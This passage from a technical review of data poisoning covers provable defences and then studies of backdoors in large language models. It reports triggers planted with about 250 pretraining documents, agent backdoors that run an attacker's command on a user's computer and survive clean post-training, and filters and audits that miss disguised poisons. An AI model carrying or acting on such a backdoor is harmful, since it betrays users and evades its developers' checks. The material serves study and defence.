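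- A bold learner chooses the longest interval that contains no negative examples. It labels one gap positive, so its error is 1%.

An attacker who wants the bold learner to misclassify 0.357 adds a negative example to every gap except the one around that number. That gap is now the longest, so the learner labels it positive. The same attack works for every number outside the training set, so the attackable rate is 100%.

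The attacker can affect the cautious learner only by adding a positive example, and any such example would be mislabelled. If there were a true positive interval, correctly labelled poisons could only stretch the learner's interval towards it and make the learner more accurate. Two learners with similarly low error can therefore differ completely in their vulnerability, and ordinary test accuracy would not reveal the difference.

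### Linear classifiers and the cost of a margin

Some hypothesis classes have no safe learner. These include linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, even though they are easy to learn from clean data.

Blum and colleagues' proof uses a sphere. The true boundary cuts the sphere in a circle, and all the clean examples lie on that circle and are positive. The attacker adds an equal number of points on a second circle of the same size, which touches the first only at the target. These points are correctly labelled negative because they lie on the other side of the true boundary. The training set now contains a positive circle and a negative circle that meet at the target. Either circle could be the one with the clean examples, and the target's label depends on which it is. The learner can only guess, so it will be wrong half the time on every new target, however many clean examples it has.

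A margin, an empty band around the boundary, makes defence possible again. The learner can divide the space into cells too small to contain both labels, then give each cell the label of any example it finds there. But this can take many cells. The table shows how many examples Blum and colleagues' formulas require for an attackable rate of 1% with 95% confidence, when the attacker can add unlimited correctly labelled poisons.

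| Class of rules | Clean examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| Any class of VC dimension 1, such as thresholds on a line | 600 |
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 15,000 |
| Linear classifiers in 10 dimensions, with a margin of 1/8 | 3.4 quadrillion |
| Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, with no margin | No number suffices |

A better learner could improve on the third row, but not by enough to help with images. Blum and colleagues prove that the number of examples every learner needs grows exponentially with the dimension. For inputs with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and a margin of 1/8, some distributions require at least 2.2 billion clean examples to reduce the attackable rate to one in sixteen.

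Support vector machines are among the most efficient ways to learn a linear rule from clean data, but they are vulnerable to even a single poison. They choose the linear boundary with the widest margin, so one correctly labelled example close to the target can move the boundary past it. On the worst distributions, a support vector machine would need more than 500 million clean examples to withstand this attack, given inputs of the same size and a similar attackable rate.

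### Correct labels and a limited budget

If the attacker can add only $t$ poisons, every class of finite VC dimension $d$ again has a safe learner. It needs roughly $dt/\varepsilon$ examples for an attackable rate of $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner takes a vote, this time among models trained on $10t+1$ separate blocks of data. For 500 poisons, $d=10$ and an attackable rate of 10%, the formula gives 50,000 examples. This matches the earlier calculation, where 500 poisons among 50,000 examples gave $d\eta=0.1$.

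Blum and colleagues also construct classes for which every learner needs about that many examples, even when all the attacker's labels are correct. Their voting method works just as well against false labels. They conclude that correct labels don't make the defender's task fundamentally easier in the worst case, although they could help for particular classes or learners. So clean-label attacks with a limited budget don't need a separate worst-case theory.

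A robust learner must also use data efficiently. Blum and colleagues prove that if a deterministic learner's attackable rate shrinks to zero as the number of training examples $n$ grows, it must shrink at least as fast as a constant divided by $n$. The learner's ordinary error can't exceed its attackable rate, so it must fall at least that fast too. The error of many standard learners falls more slowly by a logarithmic factor, which rules them out as robust learners for some classes.

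### Certifying that a prediction is correct

Voting certificates guarantee that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that labels everything negative is stable against any amount of poisoning. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that can certify correctness, provided the true rule belongs to the class the learner considers.

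For each possible label of the test input, the learner finds the rule that gives the input that label and makes the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose that, on 1,000 training examples, the best rule that labels the input a frog makes five errors and the best rule that labels it an airplane makes 62. If the attacker altered at most 61 examples, the true rule makes at most 61 errors on the poisoned data, so it can't label the input an airplane. The learner answers "frog" and certifies the answer against up to 61 altered examples. If the two error counts are equal, the learner abstains.

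Balcan and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can certify more inputs. Suppose a second rule disagrees with the true one on a fraction $2\eta$ of the training examples and also on the test input. The attacker can relabel half of the training examples on which the rules disagree to match the second rule. The resulting dataset is equally far from what either rule would have produced, so the learner can't safely answer. An input can therefore be certified against a fraction $\eta$ of poisoned examples only if all the rules within $2\eta$ of the true one agree on it.

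For linear classifiers through the centre of a $d$-dimensional ball, with data spread evenly inside it, the share of certifiable inputs is at least

$$1-\pi\sqrt{d}\,(2\eta+\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. With $d=9$, $\eta=1\%$ and $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, the learner can certify over 80% of inputs. With 3,072 dimensions, the formula guarantees nothing once the attacker controls 0.3% of the data.

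The method fails completely for a class of rules flexible enough to fit any labelling. Such a class contains one rule with no training errors that calls a new image a frog and another that calls it an airplane, so the learner would abstain on every image it had not seen in training. To certify correctness for deep networks, someone would first have to justify a much narrower class that still contains the true rule.

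### Learning when to abstain

Blum and colleagues asked whether a learner could defend against unlimited correctly labelled poisons if it were allowed to answer "I don't know". Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this question in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, where inputs arrive one at a time. Each input is either a genuine random draw or chosen by the attacker. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Mistakes always count against it, but abstentions count only when the input was genuine. The attacker may choose half the inputs, or even all of them.

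Goel and colleagues showed that a learner can keep both mistakes and unnecessary abstentions low for any class of finite VC dimension if it knows the distribution of the genuine inputs. These classes include the linear classifiers that have no safe learner in Blum and colleagues' setting. In the example with two circles, the learner would know from the distribution which circle was genuine.

Developers rarely know the distribution, and recent work has focused on removing the assumption that they do. A 2025 thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected part of Goel and colleagues' argument for unknown distributions. It also gave a first result for noisy labels, but only for thresholds on an interval when the distribution is known. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studied unknown distributions for more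 general classes.

The latest results come from *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026). When the learner knows the distribution, the paper's guarantee holds even against an attacker who adapts the injected inputs from round to round. When the distribution is unknown, the paper gives a learner for every class of finite VC dimension and proves that its balance between mistakes and abstentions is essentially the best possible. But this result assumes the attacker fixes the injected inputs in advance, whereas a targeted poisoner adapts to the training data and the target. When the attacker adapts and the distribution is unknown, the paper's guarantees cover only some classes.

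### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All of these bounds depend on the hardest distribution or the flexibility of a whole class. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a limit for a single prediction. Suppose the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a certain input correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that about $N/n$ poisons in a training set of $N$ examples, up to a constant factor, are enough to make any defence no better than random guessing on that input. If a photograph takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, about 50 poisons in a training set of 50,000 would be enough under the conjecture.

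Intuitively, a random sample of $n$ examples would then contain about one poisoned example, so the learner is no longer guaranteed enough clean data. The limit varies by input. Wang and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so it should also be harder to poison.

The conjecture counts insertions and removals separately, so altering 500 images counts as 1,000 changes. Ignoring constants, a defence could withstand this on CIFAR-10 only if some learner could classify the target correctly after seeing about 50 clean images, or five per class.

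Wang and colleagues analysed three settings:

- In the first, a perfect feature extractor has already sorted the inputs into $k$ clusters, and the learner only has to match clusters to labels. It needs about $k$ examples to see one from the target's cluster. The attacker can defeat it by swapping the labels of two clusters, which takes a fraction of the data proportional to $1/k$.
- In the second, there are $m$ equally common inputs whose labels have nothing to do with one another, so the learner has to memorise them. It needs about $m$ examples to see the target, and the attacker only has to relabel the target's copies, which are $1/m$ of the data.
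- In the third, each of $k$ classes forms a round Gaussian cloud, and an input belongs to the class with the nearest centre. The attacker makes the second-nearest class look as if it were the nearest.

In the first two settings, learners must also treat the labels symmetrically. If someone swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data, a learner's predictions would have to swap too. This excludes learners that ignore the data and always give the same answer.

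If the conjecture is true, no defence can improve on voting by more than a constant factor, although that factor can matter a great deal in practice. A developer could split $N$ examples into $N/n$ groups of $n$ and train a model on each, so that every model has just enough data. If the correct label leads by a fixed share of the votes, the attacker has to change a fixed share of the $N/n$ models. With 50 groups and a lead of 60% of the votes, that takes about 15 poisons.

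The way to a stronger defence would then be to find learners that need less data. The data augmentation behind Wang and colleagues' larger certificates let models reach the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on traffic signs, so the data could be split into more groups. A defence based on nearest neighbours had seemed much more robust than voting when low accuracy was acceptable, but voting did about as well when Wang and colleagues gave its models the same image features.

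As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a general proof or refutation of the conjecture, but another coin example shows that its formal statement is too broad. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. A learner needs about 4,100 clean tosses to identify heads as the likelier side with 90% probability. With a million tosses, the conjecture puts the lethal dose at around 240, up to a constant. But about 510,000 of those tosses would be heads, so an attacker would have to change about 10,000 of them to tails to defeat a learner that takes the majority. The majority rule also treats heads and tails symmetrically, as the conjecture's first two settings require.

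No constant can close this gap. If a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time and is tossed 100 million times, the conjectured dose is still around 240, but the attacker would need to change about 100,000 tosses. In general, a lead of $\delta$ over one half takes about $1/\delta^2$ clean tosses to detect, but the attacker has to change a fraction $\delta$ of the data to erase it.

The same thing happens in the Gaussian setting when the two nearest centres are almost equally far from the input. Wang and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the number of clean examples a learner needs there, and the true number can be much larger. So the conjecture can hold only for a narrower range of tasks, perhaps those with little noise near the target.

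Voting still works well in the coin example if every toss forms its own group, because the attacker then has to change as many tosses as with the simple majority. So the best group size for a noisy task can be much smaller than the number of examples a model needs to be reliable on its own.

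## Do these defences work for large language models?

No defence has yet proved reliable for large language models. Filters catch crude poisons but miss well-disguised ones. Later safety training has weakened some planted behaviours but left others almost intact. Certificates for generated text now exist, but they cover only data used after pretraining and, in open conversation, only the opening words of an answer.

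### What changes with text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents, most of them from the web. In the later stages, called post-training, developers fine-tune it on sample conversations, train it on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and often reward it for completing tasks. An attacker can poison any stage, but a behaviour planted early has to survive the later ones.

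Replacing even one token is a visible edit that may alter a text's meaning, so text has no natural perturbation bound and no equivalent of changing a pixel by eight colour levels. A developer also can't add faint noise to a sentence, so the closest thing to purification is having another model rewrite it.

The idea of a correct label also becomes vague. In pretraining, the label is the next token, so every document is correctly labelled by definition. In later training stages, a question can have many acceptable answers. The closest equivalent to a clean-label attack uses text that a careful reader would consider harmless.

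Finally, a language model's output is a sequence of tokens. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives typical figures of 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 100 tokens per answer. That allows about 10<sup>470</sup> different answers, compared with ten for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Many of these answers differ only in wording, so an attack that changes the answer may do no harm, and the same harmful answer can be worded in many ways.

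### About 250 documents, whatever the model's size

Researchers had usually assumed that a poisoner needs to control a certain percentage of the pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including some of each size, were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

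The planted backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training the two smaller models on half or twice as much clean data made little difference.

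Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They also saw it in fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate.

One plausible reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo the association. In the image attacks described earlier, by contrast, thousands of clean airplane pictures work against the poisons.

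The study has important limits. It used models of at most 13 billion parameters and did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data alone. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety guardrails.

### Why fractions can mislead

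If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, a defence that works when 1% of the data is poisoned may fail against an attack that succeeds with a far smaller fraction. Spectral signatures look for directions in which poisons increase the variance of the features. In the earlier example, poisoning 1% of the frogs and shifting the poisoned ones by 5 units added about 0.25 to the variance. If 0.00016% were poisoned, the same shift would add only 0.00004.

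Evaluations of filters also need to count the poisons left behind. A filter that catches 95% of 5,000 poisoned documents still leaves 250. False positives matter less than they did for CIFAR-10, because a developer with billions of web pages can lose some clean ones without much harm.

Theorems stated in terms of the poisoned fraction $\eta$ need similar care. Learning theory gives an error of order $d\eta$, where $d$ is the model's VC dimension and $\eta=b/n$ for $b$ poisons in a dataset of size $n$. If $b$ and $d$ are fixed, this error shrinks as the dataset grows. But developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, and if $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, then $d\eta=db/n$ stays the same for a fixed $b$. This fits the main result, but not the tests in which the model's size was fixed and the amount of clean data varied. The formula also describes the worst case and does not predict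 how a particular model will behave.

Voting certificates protect an output against a set number of poisoned examples, so they address the threat directly, but they require splitting the training data among many models. To certify an output against 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agree. Splitting the 13-billion-parameter model's data among them would leave each with about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters.

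### What later studies found

Results from 2026 support the finding in some settings and contradict it in others. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, their results roughly fit a fixed count. A 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% were both trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens. Their preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, despite a tenfold difference in the poisoned fraction. The match is looser for some other pairs of models.

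Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. Poisoning with 250 documents never worked at any of three model sizes. However, their documents were about 200 tokens long instead of 1,680, so the models saw about an eighth as much poisoned text.

Results also varied when the number of documents was the same. With 50,000 documents and the same trigger, the attack worked on 0.6% of prompts for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from one training run. When Hu and colleagues repeated a heavier attack on the largest model three times, success ranged from 4% to 20%, so chance may explain much of the difference between models.

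Draganov and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data to change a model's opinions and found that the percentage of poisoned examples determined the attack's success. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. These percentages are far larger than those in the pretraining studies.

The fraction also matters for indiscriminate poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects a model's ability to predict clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted fraction, the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was approximately

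$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. They prove that $a$ should normally equal 2 if the training loss changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$ and the clean model has reached its optimum. Poisoning then moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples with an unusually large influence. In either case, adding clean data dilutes this kind of damage. With an exponent of 2, halving the poisoned fraction would cut the damage to a quarter.

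### Checking where data came from

Provenance checks establish where each document came from and whether it has changed since someone selected it. LAION-400M was open to the expired-domain attack described earlier because it distributes links instead of images, so a domain's new owner can swap the images. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), puts the attack's cost at about $60.

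A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can prevent such swaps. If the dataset's compiler publishes a hash for every file, a developer can discard any download that doesn't match. But a hash can't reveal poison that was already in the file when the compiler recorded the hash. Another survey, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), calls poisoning in large training pipelines an open problem, partly because developers can't easily verify every source.

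Web pages that accept comments are a particular difficulty, because the site may be trustworthy while the commenter is not. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text in comments reaches a training set, using simulations instead of posting on real sites:

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the quality filters | 5.5% |
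| All three | 0.13% |

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the public dataset whose filters they used. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. The filters did little to single out poison. They removed most pages for other reasons, and pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

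Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. None of this would protect fine-tuning data, which developers often buy from contractors. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor.

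### Filtering and rewriting

Text filters work well when the poisoned text looks odd. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a language model judge and a check for unusual word frequencies each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset.

These defences do much worse when the poison resembles ordinary text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of several filters, including a language-model judge, on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples. The poisoning method that Draganov and colleagues reported in February 2026 survived 11 data-level defences.

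Some developers already have a model rewrite web text before training, which also has mixed results as a defence. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poisons made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A faithful rewrite keeps a document's meaning, so it also keeps any poison that consists of a plausible claim.

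### Later training and audits

Post-training weakened the company preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments, especially in larger models. With 0.1% poison, the increase in preference fell from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training. With their more effective trigger, the final attack success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the largest model did so 51% of the time.

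Post-training even made the behaviour more frequent. The largest model's success rate was 30% before post-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The first stage of clean fine-tuning raised the rate to 92%, and the next two stages barely changed it.

The trigger may explain why the two studies disagree. Clean post-training can change how a model answers ordinary questions about companies, but it is unlikely to correct a response to a trigger that rarely or never appears in the post-training data. The studies also differed in model size, training data and measures of success, so this explanation needs a direct test.

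Ordinary evaluations would not have exposed Hu and colleagues' backdoor, because the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean model averaged 58.3%. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the finished model as well as its data, using methods that examine the model's internal workings. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisons first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

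The defender still has to know what to look for. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models directly, a judge flagged a problem in every test of a model with an untriggered bias, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Their audits did much worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger, and an automated auditing tool barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

For agents, Hu and colleagues see more promise in checking actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command to act. A developer can run commands in an isolated environment, permit only approved ones or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures limit the harm but don't remove the backdoor, and they offer less protection when the harmful output is text that a person reads and believes.

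### Certificates for generated text

Ghitu and Wicker extended voting certificates from single labels to text. They certify two properties:

- Stability means that no attacker within the poison budget can change any of the first $L$ tokens of an answer.
- Validity means that no such attacker can make the model produce a specified harmful output.

As in Deep Partition Aggregation, the developer trains each model on a separate part of the data. All the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, and then vote on the next token. Each token gets its own certificate, which assumes that the preceding text is unchanged. The smallest of these certificates holds for the whole passage. If the passage changes, some token must change first, and the text before it is intact, so that token's certificate applies.

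Validity can be much easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word in a cleaning recipe, with 11 votes for "water", eight for "vinegar", one for "soap" and none for "ammonia". Switching two votes from "water" to "vinegar" changes the result, so the word is stable against only one change to the data. But an attacker who wants "ammonia" has to give it more votes than either leading word. That takes seven switched votes, five from "water" and two from "vinegar", so the certificate covers up to six changes.

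Voting token by token is slow because every model has to finish before the next vote can start. The models can instead write whole phrases and vote on those, but their votes then scatter among phrases that differ only slightly. Ghitu and Wicker also certify groups of prompts together. The guarantee for a group is stronger because an attacker who has to succeed on every prompt must spread the same poison budget across all of them.

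Their largest certificates are for agents that choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For the median test request, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data, to get the agent to choose a different tool. As before, altering an example counts as two changes, so this corresponds to about 125 altered examples. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics card, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

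Guarantees for conversation are much shorter. With 20 models trained on human preferences, the best method certified about eight tokens on average as stable against one change to the data, and about one token against nine. For validity, the averages were 20–25 tokens against one change and 8–9 against nine. Certifying prompts together raised the validity average against nine changes to 21–23 tokens. Validity covers only the harmful wording the developer specifies, so an attacker might still get the same advice in other words.

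All these models started from the same pretrained model, and the certificates are valid only if that model is clean. A backdoor planted in pretraining would be present in every copy, and the vote would offer no certified protection against it.

Voting also worked well against actual attacks. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models insert a chosen subject, such as Tesla, into their answers. Voting among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 40–48% to below 6% in the cases where it had been most effective. Across all 24 comparisons, the success rate without voting ranged from about 1% to 49%, and voting reduced it every time.

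The certificates can't explain this, because with 20 models they cover at most about ten changes and the attacker made far more. One possible explanation is that each model was trained on the same percentage of poison but only a twentieth as many poisoned examples. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage, splitting the data weakens the attack even when every part contains poison. Testing a single model trained on a twentieth of the data would separate this effect from that of voting.

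### Who might poison a language model?

In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data where AI companies' web crawlers will find them. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs. The group considers machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says it wants to "inflict damage" on AI systems. According to an anonymous source, its members work for major US AI companies.

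This is evidence only of intention, since Landymore reports no damage to any model and says it remains to be seen how many sites will take part and whether companies can easily filter out the data. The 250-document result doesn't imply that the campaign will succeed, because that result concerns a specific response to a trigger, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general. Halder and colleagues' work is more relevant and suggests that the effect will depend on how much of the training data the campaign can supply.

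Other attackers might want control of a particular system. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security report from November, discusses how poisoned datasets and saved models could make coding agents run malicious commands. It is not evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack against a deployed model.

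## Is new theory needed?

Clean-label attacks on deep networks call for new theory, although the gap in existing theory is smaller than it first appears. A theorem published in 2024 already covers this kind of attacker, who makes small changes to real images before the developer trains by gradient descent. But its bounds become useless long before a CIFAR-10 classifier finishes training. Against an attacker who can replace a few examples with anything, existing theory may already be close to the best possible.

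### Voting and learners that need less data

If each model in a voting defence trains on $n$ of the $N$ training images, and the winning label leads by a share $\Delta$ of the votes, the certificate covers about

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n}$$

insertions or deletions. Halving $n$ at the same lead therefore doubles the certificate. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so progress should come mainly from learners that need less data.

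Wang and colleagues used augmentation to double voting's certificates on CIFAR-10 and triple them on traffic signs. They used AutoAugment, a published collection of image distortions tuned to particular datasets. Because the models then needed less data, the team could divide it into more groups while keeping each model about as accurate as before. One CIFAR-10 version used distortions tuned on CIFAR-10 itself. A defender with only a poisoned copy could not safely tune them that way, but distortions tuned for ImageNet worked about as well. Augmentation may not account for all of the gain, because the new runs also used smaller batches, a lower learning rate and three to five times as many passes through the data. This hardly affects the argument, since the models learned more from each image either way.

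The gains would have to continue for a long time. In Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 50 models, the correct label led by about 36% of the votes on the median CIFAR-10 test image. At that lead, certifying a prediction against 500 altered images, counted as 1,000 changes, would require splitting the training set into groups of nine images, fewer than one per class.

A model could learn from so few images only if it started with good features. Levine and Feizi's certificates for 392 flipped labels relied on shared features learned from the suspect images. If equally good features came from images the attacker could not reach, similar votes would protect against about 392 insertions or deletions of any kind, or 196 altered images.

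Even a constant-factor improvement can be useful. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared very wide networks trained on all the data with voting ensembles of the same networks, and found that the single networks had higher certified accuracy against flipped labels. In telling handwritten 1s from 7s, one of the single networks still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble's was zero. Splitting the data helped when the models had little regularisation, the penalty that stops a model from following individual examples too closely. Voting may therefore help most when the learner is already fragile.

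The conjecture also concerns a much stronger attacker than the one in gradient matching. Wang and colleagues' general argument for it starts with two data distributions that differ in only a fraction $\delta$ of their examples but have different correct answers on the target. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by replacing a fraction $\delta$ of the data. With $\delta=1\%$, the learner needs roughly 100 examples and the attacker has to replace 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000.

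An attacker who can change each colour value by at most 8 levels usually can't make those replacements, because each new image would have to be within 8 levels of the one it replaces, and unrelated photographs are almost never that close. The argument therefore sets no limit on how well a defence could do against small perturbations, and voting may be far from the best possible defence against them.

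### Which theorem covers the real attack?

Few theorems concern attackers who can only make small changes to real images. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 earlier certificates, only two of which specifically address changes to inputs whose labels stay the same. One is Weber and colleagues' smoothing method for backdoors, and the other applies to naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier.

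The closest match is the interval method behind *Abstract Gradient Training*, which Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. The table compares it with the other main approaches.

| Theory | What the attacker may do | What it offers a deep CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case budget bounds (Chornomaz and colleagues) | Replace a fixed share of the examples with anything | Nothing, because the VC dimension is too large |
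| Clean-label bounds (Blum and colleagues) | Add any correctly labelled examples | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Voting (Levine and Feizi) | Insert or delete a few examples of any kind | Cover for about four altered images |
| Denoising (Hong and colleagues) | Make changes with a small total size | A radius well over 100 times too small for gradient matching |
| Interval bounds (Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) | Change a set number of images per batch, each within a perturbation bound | A valid theorem, but useless bounds |

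The interval theorem holds for networks of any depth, and a developer can set the permitted label change to zero. Its bounds are also much tighter when the perturbations are known to be small. On a toy dataset with two classes, the bounds for 200 slightly perturbed points were about as wide as those for five flipped labels. But the bounds tend to loosen exponentially as a network gets deeper, and to widen with every training step.

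Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, tried to stop the drift by solving each training step exactly. They illustrate the benefit with a tiny network whose two inputs each lie between 0 and 2. One hidden neuron computes the inputs' sum and the other their difference, with negative values set to zero, and the output is the second neuron's value minus the first's. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and puts the output between −4 and 2. But the difference between two non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum, so the true maximum is 0, which the exact method finds.

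This precision takes a lot of computation, because the method solves two optimisation problems per parameter at every step, one for the upper limit and one for the lower. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the benchmark's 78,000 steps would require some 1.7 trillion problems. The method also discards the relationships between parameters after each step, because keeping them would make the calculation even harder. Lorenz and colleagues cite a proof that computing tight bounds on the final model belongs to a class of problems that theorists believe to be harder than NP-complete ones. A practical theorem will therefore have to use approximate bounds or rely on special properties of the network and the data.

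Gosch and colleagues certify predictions against clean-label changes by writing the attack and the training as one optimisation problem. They can do this because an infinitely wide neural network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The computation required grows with the number of labelled examples, so they apply the method to graphs of linked items in which only a few items have labels.

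The infinite-width assumption fits poorly with image classifiers trained from scratch. The gap between a real network and the idealised one shrinks in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the width of the narrowest layer. This factor is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The idealised network's features also hardly change during training, whereas those of real networks change a great deal, which is why feature collision fails against networks trained from scratch.

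As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a useful guarantee for a deep network trained from scratch on hundreds of slightly perturbed images. The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in February 2026 allows for clean-label changes, but they demonstrated it only on small linear models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' 2026 method works on CIFAR-10 but assumes that the images have not been altered.

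### Attacks that fail where nothing is certified

With evasion attacks, theory and practice nearly agree. Hong and colleagues note that if denoising certifies an accuracy of 50% under attack, a real attacker might leave the model with 55%. The gap is much larger for poisoning, where their denoising defence stopped most of the attacks they tried at perturbation sizes for which they could certify nothing. Exceptions included gradient matching with a Euclidean limit, which often survived light noise. Hong and colleagues suggest that current attacks may be far from the strongest possible, or that the certificates may be loose.

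There is good reason to think the attacks are weak. Gradient matching only approximates a solution to the attacker's problem, and none of the attackers in these tests had planned for the denoiser, although attackers who planned for data augmentation had largely overcome it. If much stronger attacks exist, the certificates' pessimism is justified and the low success rates in published tests understate the threat. Theory would then be most useful for working out how much damage the best attack with small perturbations can do. The existing lower bounds don't settle this, because they apply to attackers who replace whole examples.

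Mohgaonkar and colleagues' results show that certificates can also be very loose. With only ten models, they certified a median of 219 flipped labels on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary vote among ten models can never certify more than five. Counting votes alone therefore missed most of the ensemble's robustness. This evidence concerns flipped labels and networks of infinite width, but it shows how much a certificate can improve when its proof uses facts about how the models learn. Weber and colleagues' proof implies that smoothing certificates can improve only by using such facts.

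A third possibility is that the certificate measures the wrong quantity. Hong and colleagues' guarantee covers changes up to a certain total Euclidean size, its radius. With colour values from 0 to 1, that radius would have to be about 78 to cover gradient matching. Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated pictures are typically about 20 apart. A radius of 78 would therefore also have to cover an attacker who replaces 15 frog pictures with copies of the target airplane and keeps the label "frog".

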